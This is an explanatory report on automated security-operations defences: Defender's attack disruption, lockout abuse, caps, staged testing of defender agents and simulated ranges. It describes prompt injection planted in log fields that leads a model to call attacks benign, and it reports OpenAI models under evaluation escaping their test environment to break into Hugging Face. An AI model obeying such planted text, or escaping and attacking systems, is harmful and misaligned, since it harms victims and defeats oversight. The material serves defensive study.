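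### The educational institution: containment on day 2 and an attack on day 5

Microsoft reported another attack in March 2026, which lasted for days. The target was a large educational institution with more than 2,000 devices running Defender. The attacker worked from an unmanaged device and already had a domain administrator's account, which gives control over the directory of users and computers.

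On day 1 the attacker explored the directory and guessed passwords, and Defender raised alerts. By day 2 they had obtained credentials for several more powerful accounts, and there were signs that they had copied the directory's password database. They also created new local accounts on some computers. Defender contained five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to sign in or connect.

On day 5 the attacker used other privileged accounts, which Defender had not contained, to make changes through group policy, the Windows feature administrators use to change settings on many computers at once. The attacker's first policy switched off Defender's protections. Defender detected the tampering and temporarily stopped about 700 devices from accepting new policies. About ten minutes after creating the first policy, the attacker created another that told each device to copy and run ransomware,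 but this policy did not lead to any devices being encrypted. The attacker was also sending ransomware directly to devices over Windows file sharing, and this encrypted some of them before Defender contained more than a dozen further accounts and other assets.

The pause protected about 85% of devices from the first policy, so the attacker may have switched off protections on the rest. Windows computers normally check for new policies about every 90 minutes. This gives a defender time to intervene, but some computers will always be due to check just after the attacker acts.

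Microsoft also reports a protection rate of about 97%, but describes it inconsistently. The figure refers to the attacker's "attempted encryption activity" in the summary, but to the devices the attacker tried to encrypt in the results. The two rates could differ a lot, because one device can face many attempts. Microsoft also writes that 700 devices "were saved from encryption, achieving a 97% protection rate". If those 700 were 97% of the devices targeted, the attacker encrypted about 22 others. However, 700 is also the number of devices that applied the pause, and Microsoft gives no count of encrypted devices.

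Containing five accounts slowed the attacker but did not force them out. Anyone with a copy of the password database may be able to use almost any account in it, so far more accounts were at risk than Defender had caught being misused. Microsoft argues that a SOC working manually can't keep pace with an attacker who operates in minutes. That is a fair point about the ten minutes between the two policies, but about three days passed between the first containment and the ransomware, and Microsoft does not say what the institution's staff did in that time. Three days was probably long enough to start replacing the passwords of the most powerful accounts.

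### Restricting what the intruder has not reached

The pause on new policies is part of predictive shielding, which Microsoft announced in November 2025. Predictive shielding restricts accounts and devices that the attacker seems likely to use next, while ordinary attack disruption acts on those the attacker already controls.

Microsoft bases the prediction on a map of the organisation's devices, accounts, permissions and weaknesses. Defender marks the attacker's known activity on the map, works out what the attacker can reach from there and uses past attacks to estimate the most likely path. For example, an administrator who signs in to a server may leave credentials in its memory. If an intruder then runs a password-stealing tool on that server, Defender can restrict the administrator's account before anybody misuses it.

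Predictive shielding has three actions: pausing new group policies, preventing a device from restarting in Safe Mode (where some security software doesn't run) and containing users. Only user containment was generally available by June 2026. It is less restrictive in predictive shielding than in ordinary attack disruption, because it blocks new sessions but leaves existing ones open. This lets an administrator finish legitimate work, but an intruder who has already signed in to the same account can continue too.

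Microsoft lets customers review and undo all three actions. However, its activity log labels them "Attack Disruption", the same label it uses for actions against accounts known to be compromised. An analyst who doesn't recognise the type of action could easily assume that a restricted administrator account had already been misused.

Microsoft illustrates the benefit with an attack on a public-sector organisation in June and July 2025. Within 24 hours of getting in, the attacker had copied the directory's passwords. Defender blocked accounts as the attacker misused them, but the attacker kept switching to others and got into at least 14 servers by trying passwords across many accounts. Partway through the campaign, Microsoft activated predictive shielding, and Defender began restricting exposed accounts before anyone misused them, including one of the most powerful in the directory. The attacker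 broke into three more servers to look for new passwords, and the campaign ended on 28 July.

This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it compares before and after within a single attack. The attacker had been able to read every mailbox since early in the campaign and may already have obtained what they wanted. They also used a top-level administrator's account at one point after Defender had begun restricting such accounts, so the protection had gaps.

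Wrong predictions are also hard to identify. If Defender restricts an account and the intruder never tries to use it, the restriction may have been unnecessary, or it may have led the intruder to try something else. Microsoft says the confidence principles for attack disruption also apply to predictive shielding, but it does not explain what counts as a false positive when the predicted attack never happens.

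### What Microsoft's accuracy figures could mean

Some sources give accuracy figures other than the 99% precision threshold. Cyber Security News reports that attack disruption "operates with above 99.99% confidence thresholds", while Microsoft wrote in November 2025 of "over 99% confidence". The Cyber Security News figures need some caution, because the same article credits Defender with a 300% decrease in the likelihood of successful encryption attacks, and a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%.

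The two figures could both be accurate. The 99.99% may be the score a case must get from Defender's models before Defender acts, and 99% the minimum share of verdicts that later prove correct. At most about 1 verdict in 10,000 would be wrong if the scores were well calibrated, but if the models were overconfident, verdicts on cases scored at 99.99% might be correct only 99% of the time, which would still meet the precision threshold.

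The difference matters at Microsoft's scale. In the same November announcement, the company said attack disruption had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts "in recent months". If the error rate applied to individual accounts, about 50 of those actions would have been mistakes at 99.99% and about 5,000 at 99%.

But Microsoft doesn't say whether the rate applies to accounts, and its definition refers to detectors. Suppose a system acts on 100 incidents. Ninety-nine are real attacks, and it disables two accounts in each. The other is a data migration that it mistakes for an attack, disabling 50 accounts. The system was right about 99% of incidents but only about 80% of accounts (198 out of 248), and the second figure matters more to employees who can't sign in.

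Even so, 99% precision is a demanding standard when attacks are so rare. Correlating whole incidents helps Defender somewhat, and it can also keep its precision high by acting only in the clearest cases. Precision doesn't count the attacks that Defender leaves alone, and the number of real attacks, which is needed to calculate the share it stops, is missing. The number of customers and devices under protection is also missing, so nobody can work out how often an ordinary company should expect a wrongful isolation. An average could also hide a few unusual customers who suffer most of the mistakes.

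We can't get these numbers from the published cases, because Microsoft chose them knowing how they had ended. Microsoft has also described an attack in which domain controllers running Defender survived while ransomware encrypted those running another vendor's product. The other vendor could presumably find an attack with the opposite result. A vendor could find a handful of impressive successes whether its system failed in 10% of attacks or 90%. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to take every attack in a given period, including those in which Defender did nothing, and count how many it contained in time.

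A SOC needs to count wrongful isolations separately. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has not published a false-positive rate for the wider deployment of attack disruption. But each time a SOC releases a device or account, it can record whether it found an attack and how long the person was cut off. Without this record, it could not apply Zeltser's suggested limit of two false isolations a quarter.

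## Preventing attackers from turning the agent against its owner

A record of wrongful isolations shows a SOC how often its defences make mistakes, but intruders can also cause mistakes on purpose. They can imitate an attack so that the automatic response locks out legitimate users. They can plant instructions in the records that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Or they can take over the agent's account and use its permissions. Imitation also works against fixed controls, because it doesn't require a language model to make a mistake.

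### The SANS lockout experiment

Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tested how Microsoft Defender responds to an imitated intrusion. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez, a student at SANS, built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working by hand through several of them. When the activity passed Defender's confidence threshold, Defender automatically disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, locking everyone out of the domain. The test concerned account disabling, an older action, although CSO Online presents the result as a warning about automatic device isolation, which was new at the time.

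One laboratory test is enough to show that this can happen. In that set-up, at least, no limit stopped Defender before it disabled the last account. The test can't show how likely the same result would be in a company with 10,000 employees, where an attacker would need to produce convincing evidence about thousands of accounts and the SOC may have exempted some of them. CSO Online doesn't report how many of the 18 accounts the simulated intruder used. If the intruder used all of them, each decision to disable an account was arguably correct, and the fault was that nobody could sign in afterwards. If the intruder used only a few, Defender also disabled accounts that showed no sign of an intruder.

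Enriquez also describes an incident from spring 2025. An employee typed their password into a fake site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they took the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but a spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on because opting out "materially increases risk". The spokesperson added that customers can exempt particular users, devices and addresses, and can reverse any action. This is reasonable advice for most companies, but only somebody who can still sign in can reverse an action.

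Microsoft has changed the product since the 2025 incident, though not necessarily because of it. In a spring 2026 preview, it added the current status of automatic actions to each incident's page, which should prevent the confusion that Enriquez describes. AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, had already announced special containment for critical assets, but that protects devices, not accounts. Meanwhile, the automatic response can reach more accounts. Microsoft has previewed support for two outside identity services, Okta and AWS, and in November it announced that Defender can disable compromised GitHub accounts. Neither Microsoft's overview of attack disruption nor its page on exemptions mentions a maximum number of accounts.

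### Why a higher confidence threshold isn't enough

An attacker's real aim may be to trigger a lockout, and a detector that reports the attack is still correct. Raising the detector's threshold from 99% to 99.99% would therefore reduce accidental lockouts but do much less against deliberate ones. Suppose that of every 100 intruders who behave in a certain way, 99 want data and one wants to trigger a lockout. If both kinds of intruder produce the same records, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many records the detector collects.

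The 99 to 1 figure and a detector's precision are also averages over past attacks, so they may not hold for an attacker who is trying to trigger the response.

*HunterAgent* (2026) measured how tampering with logs affects a system that uses them to reconstruct attacks. Adding forged network records, equal to 5% of a computer's daily total, cut the system's precision from 90.4% to 81.7%, so the share of wrong findings nearly doubled, but recall barely changed. Deleting a tenth of the records of new programs mainly lowered recall, from 81.5% to 76.9%, while precision fell by only about two points. A SOC therefore has to consider that an intruder may have added records as well as deleted them.

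Some evidence is harder to fake than a burst of failed sign-ins. Running an administrator's tool on a company computer, for example, requires access to that computer. A SOC could require at least one sign of this kind before disabling an account, although it would then react later to attacks that begin with password guessing. It can also seek evidence that the attacker doesn't control, for example by telephoning the employee. A person's approval helps mainly because the person can gather such evidence, so an analyst who only rereads the same logs before approving adds little.

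### Instructions planted in logs

Logs contain a lot of text written by outsiders, including the web addresses they request, the usernames they try and the names of files they upload. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that a language model should therefore treat telemetry as partly written by the adversary. Decoys, fake resources set up to attract intruders, increase the risk because an intruder who writes to one can expect a defender to read the text.

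In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often text planted in logs misleads a model. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, synthetic log entries recording attacks such as password guessing, with text planted in one field that an outsider could control. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted the planted text as successful if the model called the attack harmless, omitted it, played it down or advised doing nothing.

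The tests covered four kinds of attack text, with 120 entries for each combination of text, task and defence. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, and text disguised as encoded data never worked at all. False claims to be a SOC administrator worked much better, as did text that imitated the end of a log entry followed by a verdict.

Across all four kinds, average success fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the best one. But an attacker has no reason to use the two weak kinds, so the most successful text for each task is a better guide to the risk:

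| Defence | Classify | Summarise | Recommend a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Mark fields and filter suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Mark fields and allow only set answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

By this measure, set answers had the lowest average but did no better overall than the filter. Differences of less than about nine points may be chance. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the filter and set answers together. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and their failures are easy to miss. In the 96% case, the model never explicitly labelled an attack benign, so software that searched its summaries for that label would have found nothing wrong.

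The filter replaced suspicious phrases with a neutral marker. It would probably be better if it also raised an alert, since few ordinary visitors put messages to a SOC administrator in a web address. Security testers do this too, so some alerts would be false alarms.

These results come from one small, fairly old model that had no tools, and newer models may resist the same text better. But the attacks were also simple, and *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that attackers often succeed more when they let a language model freely rewrite the planted text over hundreds of attempts. This is harder against a SOC agent because an intruder usually can't see its verdict, but they could practise on their own copy of the product. Shahriar and colleagues found that most published attacks on agents work without inside knowledge of the model, and that no single kind of defence does well on all four of robustness,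 coverage, cost and scale.

### Separating the reader from the actor

Planted text will sometimes mislead a model, so the SOC can limit what the model has the power to do. The Five Eyes guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends separate roles for reading and acting, with clear boundaries between them. The component that reads emails and logs then has no permission to change anything, and the component that acts never receives the raw text.

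*PocketAgents* (2026) describes an agent that can only submit a report, which ordinary software checks against written rules before acting on it. Every account or device the report targets must appear in the telemetry the agent received. This rule prevents action against targets the agent invented, but an attacker can get an administrator's name into the telemetry by trying to sign in as that administrator. The paper acknowledges that a crafted log line could still lead the agent to a wrong conclusion.

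The part of the agent that reads logs also needs limits, because it can see confidential records. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a tool that runs model-written programs in a confined environment with no outbound network access. Text planted in the logs might cause the model to write a harmful program, but that program couldn't send the logs to an outsider.

Separating the component that reads alerts from the one that acts slows the agent somewhat and takes a lot of engineering, and the acting component loses details that don't fit the format of the reading component's reports. Separation also does little to prevent alerts from being wrongly closed, which was the aim of every injection that Pandey and Bhujang tested. If closing an alert needs no check because it changes no system, an intruder can still persuade the reading component to close it. Pandey and Bhujang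 recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any verdict that an alert is harmless, and that it not advise inaction unless software can check the evidence.

### Taking over the agent's account

An agent signs in to other systems with a secret key or token, and anyone who steals it can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that this misuse is hard to detect because the logs show a trusted agent using its normal permissions. An attacker using a security agent's credentials is especially hard to spot, since the agent may disable accounts and isolate devices every day.

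An attacker may not need the key. In what the guidance calls the "confused deputy" pattern, someone with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to act for them. In one of its examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to request that.

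Containment software can be very powerful. According to Microsoft, the Defender component that disables accounts in a local directory acts by default as the domain controller's own system account. Cohesity, which sells data-recovery products, describes recent attacks in which intruders took over one ordinary administrator's account and used the victim's own management software to erase every enrolled device within hours. Intruders who took over an agent with permission to wipe devices could do the same. Few agents need that permission, and the only drawback of removing it is the time a person takes to wipe a device when necessary.

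Short-lived credentials limit how long an intruder can use a stolen key. The agent requests a credential for each task, and the credential expires when the task is done. An intruder who controls the agent can still request new credentials, so the service that issues them should also check whether each request fits the agent's role. The SOC then depends on this service during an attack, because the agent can't contain anything if the service fails or an intruder disables it.

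The Directorate also advises that agents should be unable to change their own permissions or write to the logs. Nor should they be able to edit the list of accounts exempt from automatic action. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a Security Administrator can edit Defender's list, so an intruder with that role could exempt the accounts they are using. A SOC should treat any unexpected change to the list as a serious alert.

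### A cap of 5% of accounts

Suppose a company with 2,000 accounts caps the number its security agent can disable at 100, or 5%, unless a person approves more. An intruder then fakes signs of an attack across the whole company, and the agent responds by disabling 20 accounts a minute. It would lock out everybody in 100 minutes without the cap, but the cap stops it after five minutes and leaves 1,900 accounts working. If each lockout wastes four hours of work, the cap reduces the loss from 8,000 hours to 400.

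If the attack is real and the intruder has stolen 600 passwords, the software could disable all 600 accounts in half an hour, but the cap stops it after five minutes, leaving 500 stolen accounts open. If the person on call takes 30 minutes to confirm, each of those accounts stays open 30 minutes longer, about the average breakout time. Calling the person when the software reaches 50 accounts would save only two and a half minutes. Letting the software take a milder step while it waits, such as requiring extra proof of identity for the remaining suspicious accounts, would help more.

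An hourly cap on automatic account lockouts only slows an attacker down. If the company allowed 100 lockouts an hour with no overall limit, an attacker could lock out all 2,000 accounts in 20 hours, perhaps over a weekend. Requiring a person to reset the cap is safer, but a false alarm on Friday night could then leave the company without automatic lockouts until somebody responds.

An attacker can also use up the cap on lockouts by getting 100 uninvolved employees locked out before using the account they want. Reserving some lockouts for the cases with the strongest evidence would make this harder but not impossible, because the attacker may be able to fake strong evidence too.

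The software that carries out the agent's actions should enforce the cap, because an attacker could use planted text or a stolen key to bypass a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. The cap should count accounts rather than commands, since Defender can now disable all of a person's linked accounts in one step.

A percentage limit restricts how many accounts the software can disable, but not which ones. All 12 of the company's administrators could be among the first 100. In Enriquez's network, 5% of 18 accounts is 0.9, so the software could disable no accounts if the company rounded down, or one if it rounded up, and that one could be the domain administrator's.

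### Administrators, emergency accounts and recovery

Privileged accounts therefore need a separate rule. If software must get approval before disabling any administrator account, attackers cannot use forged evidence to lock out the people who would repair the damage. But intruders also steal these accounts, as at the educational institution that Microsoft described, and a stolen administrator account is the worst kind to leave open while waiting for approval. A compromise is to let the software disable one administrator account immediately, provided that at least two other administrators can still sign in, and to require approval for the next. Some products already let customers set different rules for different accounts. Expel, a managed security provider, lets them list which accounts its automatic response may or may not disable.

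An emergency account, often called a "break-glass" account, is an administrator account that nobody uses in normal work and that automatic responses can't disable. One such account might have let Enriquez back into the test domain. But an intruder who obtains one gains administrator access that automatic responses can't revoke. The company should keep very few of these accounts, store their credentials offline and call somebody whenever someone signs in to one. It should also test them occasionally to make sure staff can still sign in.

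Emergency accounts still depend on the identity service. Rubrik (2025), which sells backup and recovery products, rightly points out that an intruder with the highest administrator role can lock out the emergency accounts too, and that backups don't help if nobody can reach them. An independent recovery path would include a protected copy of the directory, separate credentials for restoring it, and a way for staff to contact each other without company email. This would limit how long a lockout could last, but wouldn't prevent one. The organisation would have to pay for a second system, keep it up to date and rehearse using it, and the copy of the directory would itself be worth stealing.

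## Testing an agent before widening its authority

Caps and emergency accounts limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but they don't show how often it makes them. A SOC can measure that by testing the agent in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody and widening its authority as evidence accumulates.

### Five stages

Suppose the company with the stolen password wants an agent to isolate workstations without approval. Its test plan might look like this:

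| Stage | What the SOC measures | Pass mark | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay past incidents | Missed attacks and wrong isolations | At least 90% of attacks found, and no wrong isolation in 300 unrelated harmless cases | A new version fails an incident that the old one handled |
| Defend a simulated network (a cyber range) | Machines the attacker takes and work that users lose | Fewer machines lost than with fixed controls alone, on several networks | The agent locks itself out or stops a critical service |
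| Record recommendations without carrying them out | Agreement with analysts' decisions and with later findings | At least 30 days, and no wrong isolation in 60 unrelated recommendations | A recommendation that would have caused an outage |
| Isolate a few devices | Wrong isolations and the time to release each device | At most one wrong isolation in a quarter, with release within 30 minutes | A second wrong isolation, or a device the SOC can't release |
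| Act more widely | The same, plus attacks among the alerts the agent closed | The same limits, reviewed every quarter | A second wrong isolation in a quarter, signs of manipulation, or a new model |

The limit of two wrong isolations comes from Zeltser's sample policy. The 30 days come from Microsoft's advice to run new Defender policies in audit mode for that long before letting them block anything, as reported in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026). The other numbers are invented, and a SOC should set its own based on how much harm a wrong isolation would do.

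Replay is cheap and uses the company's own records, but the recorded events don't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent isolates a laptop at noon, the recording still shows the intruder using it at one o'clock. A cyber range can include an attacker who reacts, though its users are simulated. Recording the agent's recommendations tests it on current alerts, provided that analysts decide before they see its answer, since otherwise they may copy it. Only isolating real devices shows whether isolation works over the company's VPN and how long it takes to release a device.

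Sending an agent back a stage usually costs little. Prinos and Brush estimate that moving a Defender policy from audit to blocking costs five times as much as moving it back.

### How many clean cases are enough

An agent with no errors in a test may still make them later. If its true error rate is p and the test has n independent cases, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

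(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

About 300 cases without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.01% needs about 30,000. The 99% and 99.99% figures quoted for Microsoft's attack disruption imply error rates that differ by the same factor of 100. A single error in n cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim of below 1% would then need about 475 cases.

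The cases also have to be of the right kind. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day receives 300 harmless ones in under an hour, but if 0.01% of alerts come from attacks, it needs about 300 days to collect 300 attack alerts. At two unrelated isolation recommendations a week, collecting the 60 in the table would take 30 weeks and support only a claim that the error rate is below 5%. Collecting 300 would take nearly three years, so an ordinary company probably can't establish an error rate below 1% from its own live cases.

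Similar alerts make a test look larger than it is. If one faulty backup script triggers 300 alerts and the agent correctly dismisses the first, it will probably dismiss the other 299 for the same reason. AIDA's main test had this weakness, since nearly all of its attack alerts came from two detection rules.

A common approximation of the number of independent cases divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of alerts in each group of similar ones and r is the correlation between errors within a group. With 300 alerts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 55 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every alert in a group always gets the same result, the equivalent is only 30 cases and the bound is 10%. A SOC rarely knows r, so counting each incident or cause once is safer.

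### The CAGE challenges

Most research on autonomous defenders has stayed in simulation. Many of these defenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way.

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public competitions run by a defence research partnership of the Five Eyes countries. Entrants in the first two trained a single defender for a small company network, while the third had several defenders protect a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The best entries in the third used hand-written rules instead of learned behaviour, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023).

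Early defenders faced only a few scripted attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the first challenge's winner trained a separate policy against each of two attackers and a third policy to choose between them. A real intruder may resemble neither attacker. A third scripted attacker did nothing, so a defender could get a perfect score against it by also doing nothing. *CybORG++* (2024) found faults in the simulator used for the second challenge. Only certain kinds of successful attack reliably lowered the defender's score, and the defender's observations sometimes missed an attack altogether.

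In the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, five cooperating defenders guard separate parts of a network that includes a headquarters, two field sites and a contractor. The attacker starts in the contractor's part. Simulated users work on the machines and occasionally fall for a phishing message. A defender can monitor its zone, analyse a machine, place a decoy, remove a malicious program, restore a machine or change which zones may communicate.

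Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can send the others one byte per turn. The organisers left the byte's meaning open. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used five bits to show whose zones suspicious activity came from, two to show how severely the sender was compromised and one to show whether the sender was busy.

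The team shares a score that starts at zero and falls when users can't work, when they can't reach a service or when the attacker disrupts a system. It also falls by one point for every command to restore a machine, a charge missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Rice and colleagues reran the two main reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and then changed the attacker:

| Average score per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
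|---|---|---|
| Published | −193.7 | −129.5 |
| Reproduced | −191.3 | −131.3 |
| Standard attacker, paired test | −187.3 | −136.4 |
| More damaging attacker, paired test | −1,115.7 | −842.8 |

The published scores held up, but they are a poor measure of how well the defenders would protect a company. In the paired test, about four fifths of H-MARL's lead came from the penalty for restoring machines. The top two entries on the official leaderboard were less than five points apart, which is smaller than the standard error of about six points for KEEP's average over 100 episodes.

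The more damaging attacker used the same actions as the standard one but took control of machines faster and concentrated on disrupting them. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against it as against the standard attacker. Some of that increase would have happened with any defender, because the attacker did more harm, so the test doesn't show how much came from training against a different attacker.

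CAGE 4 also greatly simplifies the disruption that a response causes users. Restoring a machine always carries a direct penalty of one point, whereas in a company, taking a payroll computer out of service is far more disruptive on payday than on an ordinary Tuesday. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) adds that CybORG, the simulator behind the challenges, under-represents user activity and makes attackers and defenders take turns. A real SOC also has many more responses to choose from, and some of them fail. Commands can fail in CAGE 4 too, because the simulator silently discards any sent to a busy defender. When Rice and colleagues had a simple rule send restore commands without checking, only 36% took effect on H-MARL's team. A SOC should likewise count completed isolations rather than commands sent.

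### Language models against learned defenders and AI attackers

Castro and colleagues compared KEEP with a team of five language-model defenders in CAGE 4. KEEP scored better and chose actions about 104 times faster. But the language-model team used the small, dated GPT-4o mini, and each setting had only two episodes, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The language models gave reasons for their actions, which an analyst could check. They also needed careful instructions. Without a definition, one model treated "Remove" as disconnecting a machine, when the command meant deleting a malicious program.

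The two methods can work together. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* reports that, in the second CAGE challenge, advice from a language model helped a reinforcement-learning defender perform better at the start of training and improve faster. The language model took about 3.7 seconds per answer, while the learned policy took milliseconds. That delay is a serious handicap when training takes many thousands of steps, but it would matter much less against an intruder who takes minutes to spread.

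Tests on ranges of working computers come closer to the conditions of a real network. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, set AI attackers against several networks with and without AI defenders. The attackers achieved 41–100% of their goals on undefended networks and, according to the paper's summary, 0–55% on defended ones. On a military network, the defender cut the number of compromised machines from 16 to none.

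The 0–55% range leaves out one of the paper's results. On a company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, but it failed at containment, leaving the passwords unchanged and locking itself out. The attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. The tests also scored defenders by what the attacker captured, so a defender could score well while making the network hard for employees to use.

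Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 more contests between AI attackers and defenders. The attacker succeeded in all ten on a company network, while all ten on a military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the defender's model or the attacker's style did not change this pattern. The 20 runs are therefore closer to two cases than to 20 as evidence of what would happen on a third network.

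### The AI Security Institute's hardest range

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

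The models started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any company account. They had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI had not planted a route for them to find, so they did their own security research and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

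The network ran automated endpoint protection but had no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents, so the result doesn't measure what automated defence would change. A defender might have isolated a compromised machine within minutes or never noticed it. The 15.4-hour figure covers the whole unopposed attack and doesn't show when a defender could first have detected it.

Other conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A configuration error let the models imitate connections from inside the network, so they could skip the outer servers. But AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the attackers' results.

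GPT-6.2 Astra, the attacker, succeeded in all 12 runs. Applying the calculation for error rates to its zero failures shows only that its success rate on this network is probably above 78%. A more useful test for defenders would repeat the runs with no response, with fixed controls alone, and with fixed controls plus an agent, and measure how much work simulated users lost in each run.

### Separating the agent from the defences around it

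The same comparison matters outside the range, because a live agent usually works alongside automatic defences. Prinos and Brush had two language models choose Defender policies for an eight-computer test network, then attacked it with a commercial testing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6's policies produced 1.8% of the recorded blocks in its trials, and a smaller security model's policies produced 0.7%. Defender's automatic containment produced the rest. The true shares may be higher, because Defender's records combine repeated blocks by these policies, but a SOC that counted only the total would have greatly overestimated the agents' contribution.

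Recording the agent's recommendations lets the SOC see what the agent would have done before a fixed control acted. The SOC should also record whether the control had already stopped the attack, because recommending isolation for a machine that Defender has just isolated is little evidence of the agent's ability.

### Why an update reopens the question

The clean cases in a test are evidence about the version of the agent that handled them. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall but fail on a kind of alert that the old one handled well. Even retraining with the same method can change the result. Rice and colleagues trained three copies of KEEP with the same repaired procedure, and the copies' average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

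An agent's behaviour may also change without the SOC installing anything. Prinos and Brush attacked their test network on 18 May 2026 and again two days later with the same Defender settings, and the number of automatic containment events rose from 111 to 991. Old alerts may explain some of the increase, because the researchers were not yet fully clearing them between runs and found that leftover alerts made Defender react more strongly. But new types of containment action also appeared in the records during the nine days of testing, which suggests that the product itself had changed.

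Repeating the whole plan after every update would be impractical. If 60 live recommendations take 30 weeks and the vendor changes the model every three months, the agent will never finish the third stage. A SOC can instead replay its stored incidents overnight, then run the new version beside the old one without letting the new one act. Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed SENTINEL-RL for this kind of comparison. Its decision model runs as a separate service, each decision's record includes the model version, and an engineer can return to an earlier version by changing one setting. With a hosted model, the SOC needs the provider to keep the old version available for long enough.

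Repeated testing can also let a bad version through. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of handling 300 independent cases without a mistake. If a vendor tries 14 such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The SOC should therefore ask the vendor how many earlier versions failed, and reserve some test incidents that the vendor has never seen.

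## Worked case: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so readers can trace how long the defence took and what each company knew at the time. Vendors' success stories rarely include this information. But this is a single case, with an unusual attacker and a victim that knows far more about AI than most companies.

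### Timeline

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal secrets to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
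| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its own |

The summary of Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, spanning four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days largely on preparations elsewhere and were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The shorter period is the fairer one for judging Hugging Face's response.

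According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the agents' actions took place on 11 July, the day they got in.

The total is probably a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs in an outside sandbox that the agents had used as a base, and OpenAI's technical report describes agents reaching Hugging Face by other routes. Hugging Face also described a single autonomous agent, whereas METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that reviewed OpenAI's records, counted about 700 that took part (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face probably couldn't have told that there was more than one, because the agents shared tools and stolen credentials.

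### The alert and the weekend

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. A language model triages the company's security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating several of these signals flagged the compromise. A single signal would probably not have been enough. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS about a post-mortem that he co-wrote and Hugging Face's team reviewed, reports that the agents' early probes individually fell below escalation thresholds. Extracts from the technical report, which skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describe the successful path as hidden among thousands of failed attempts.

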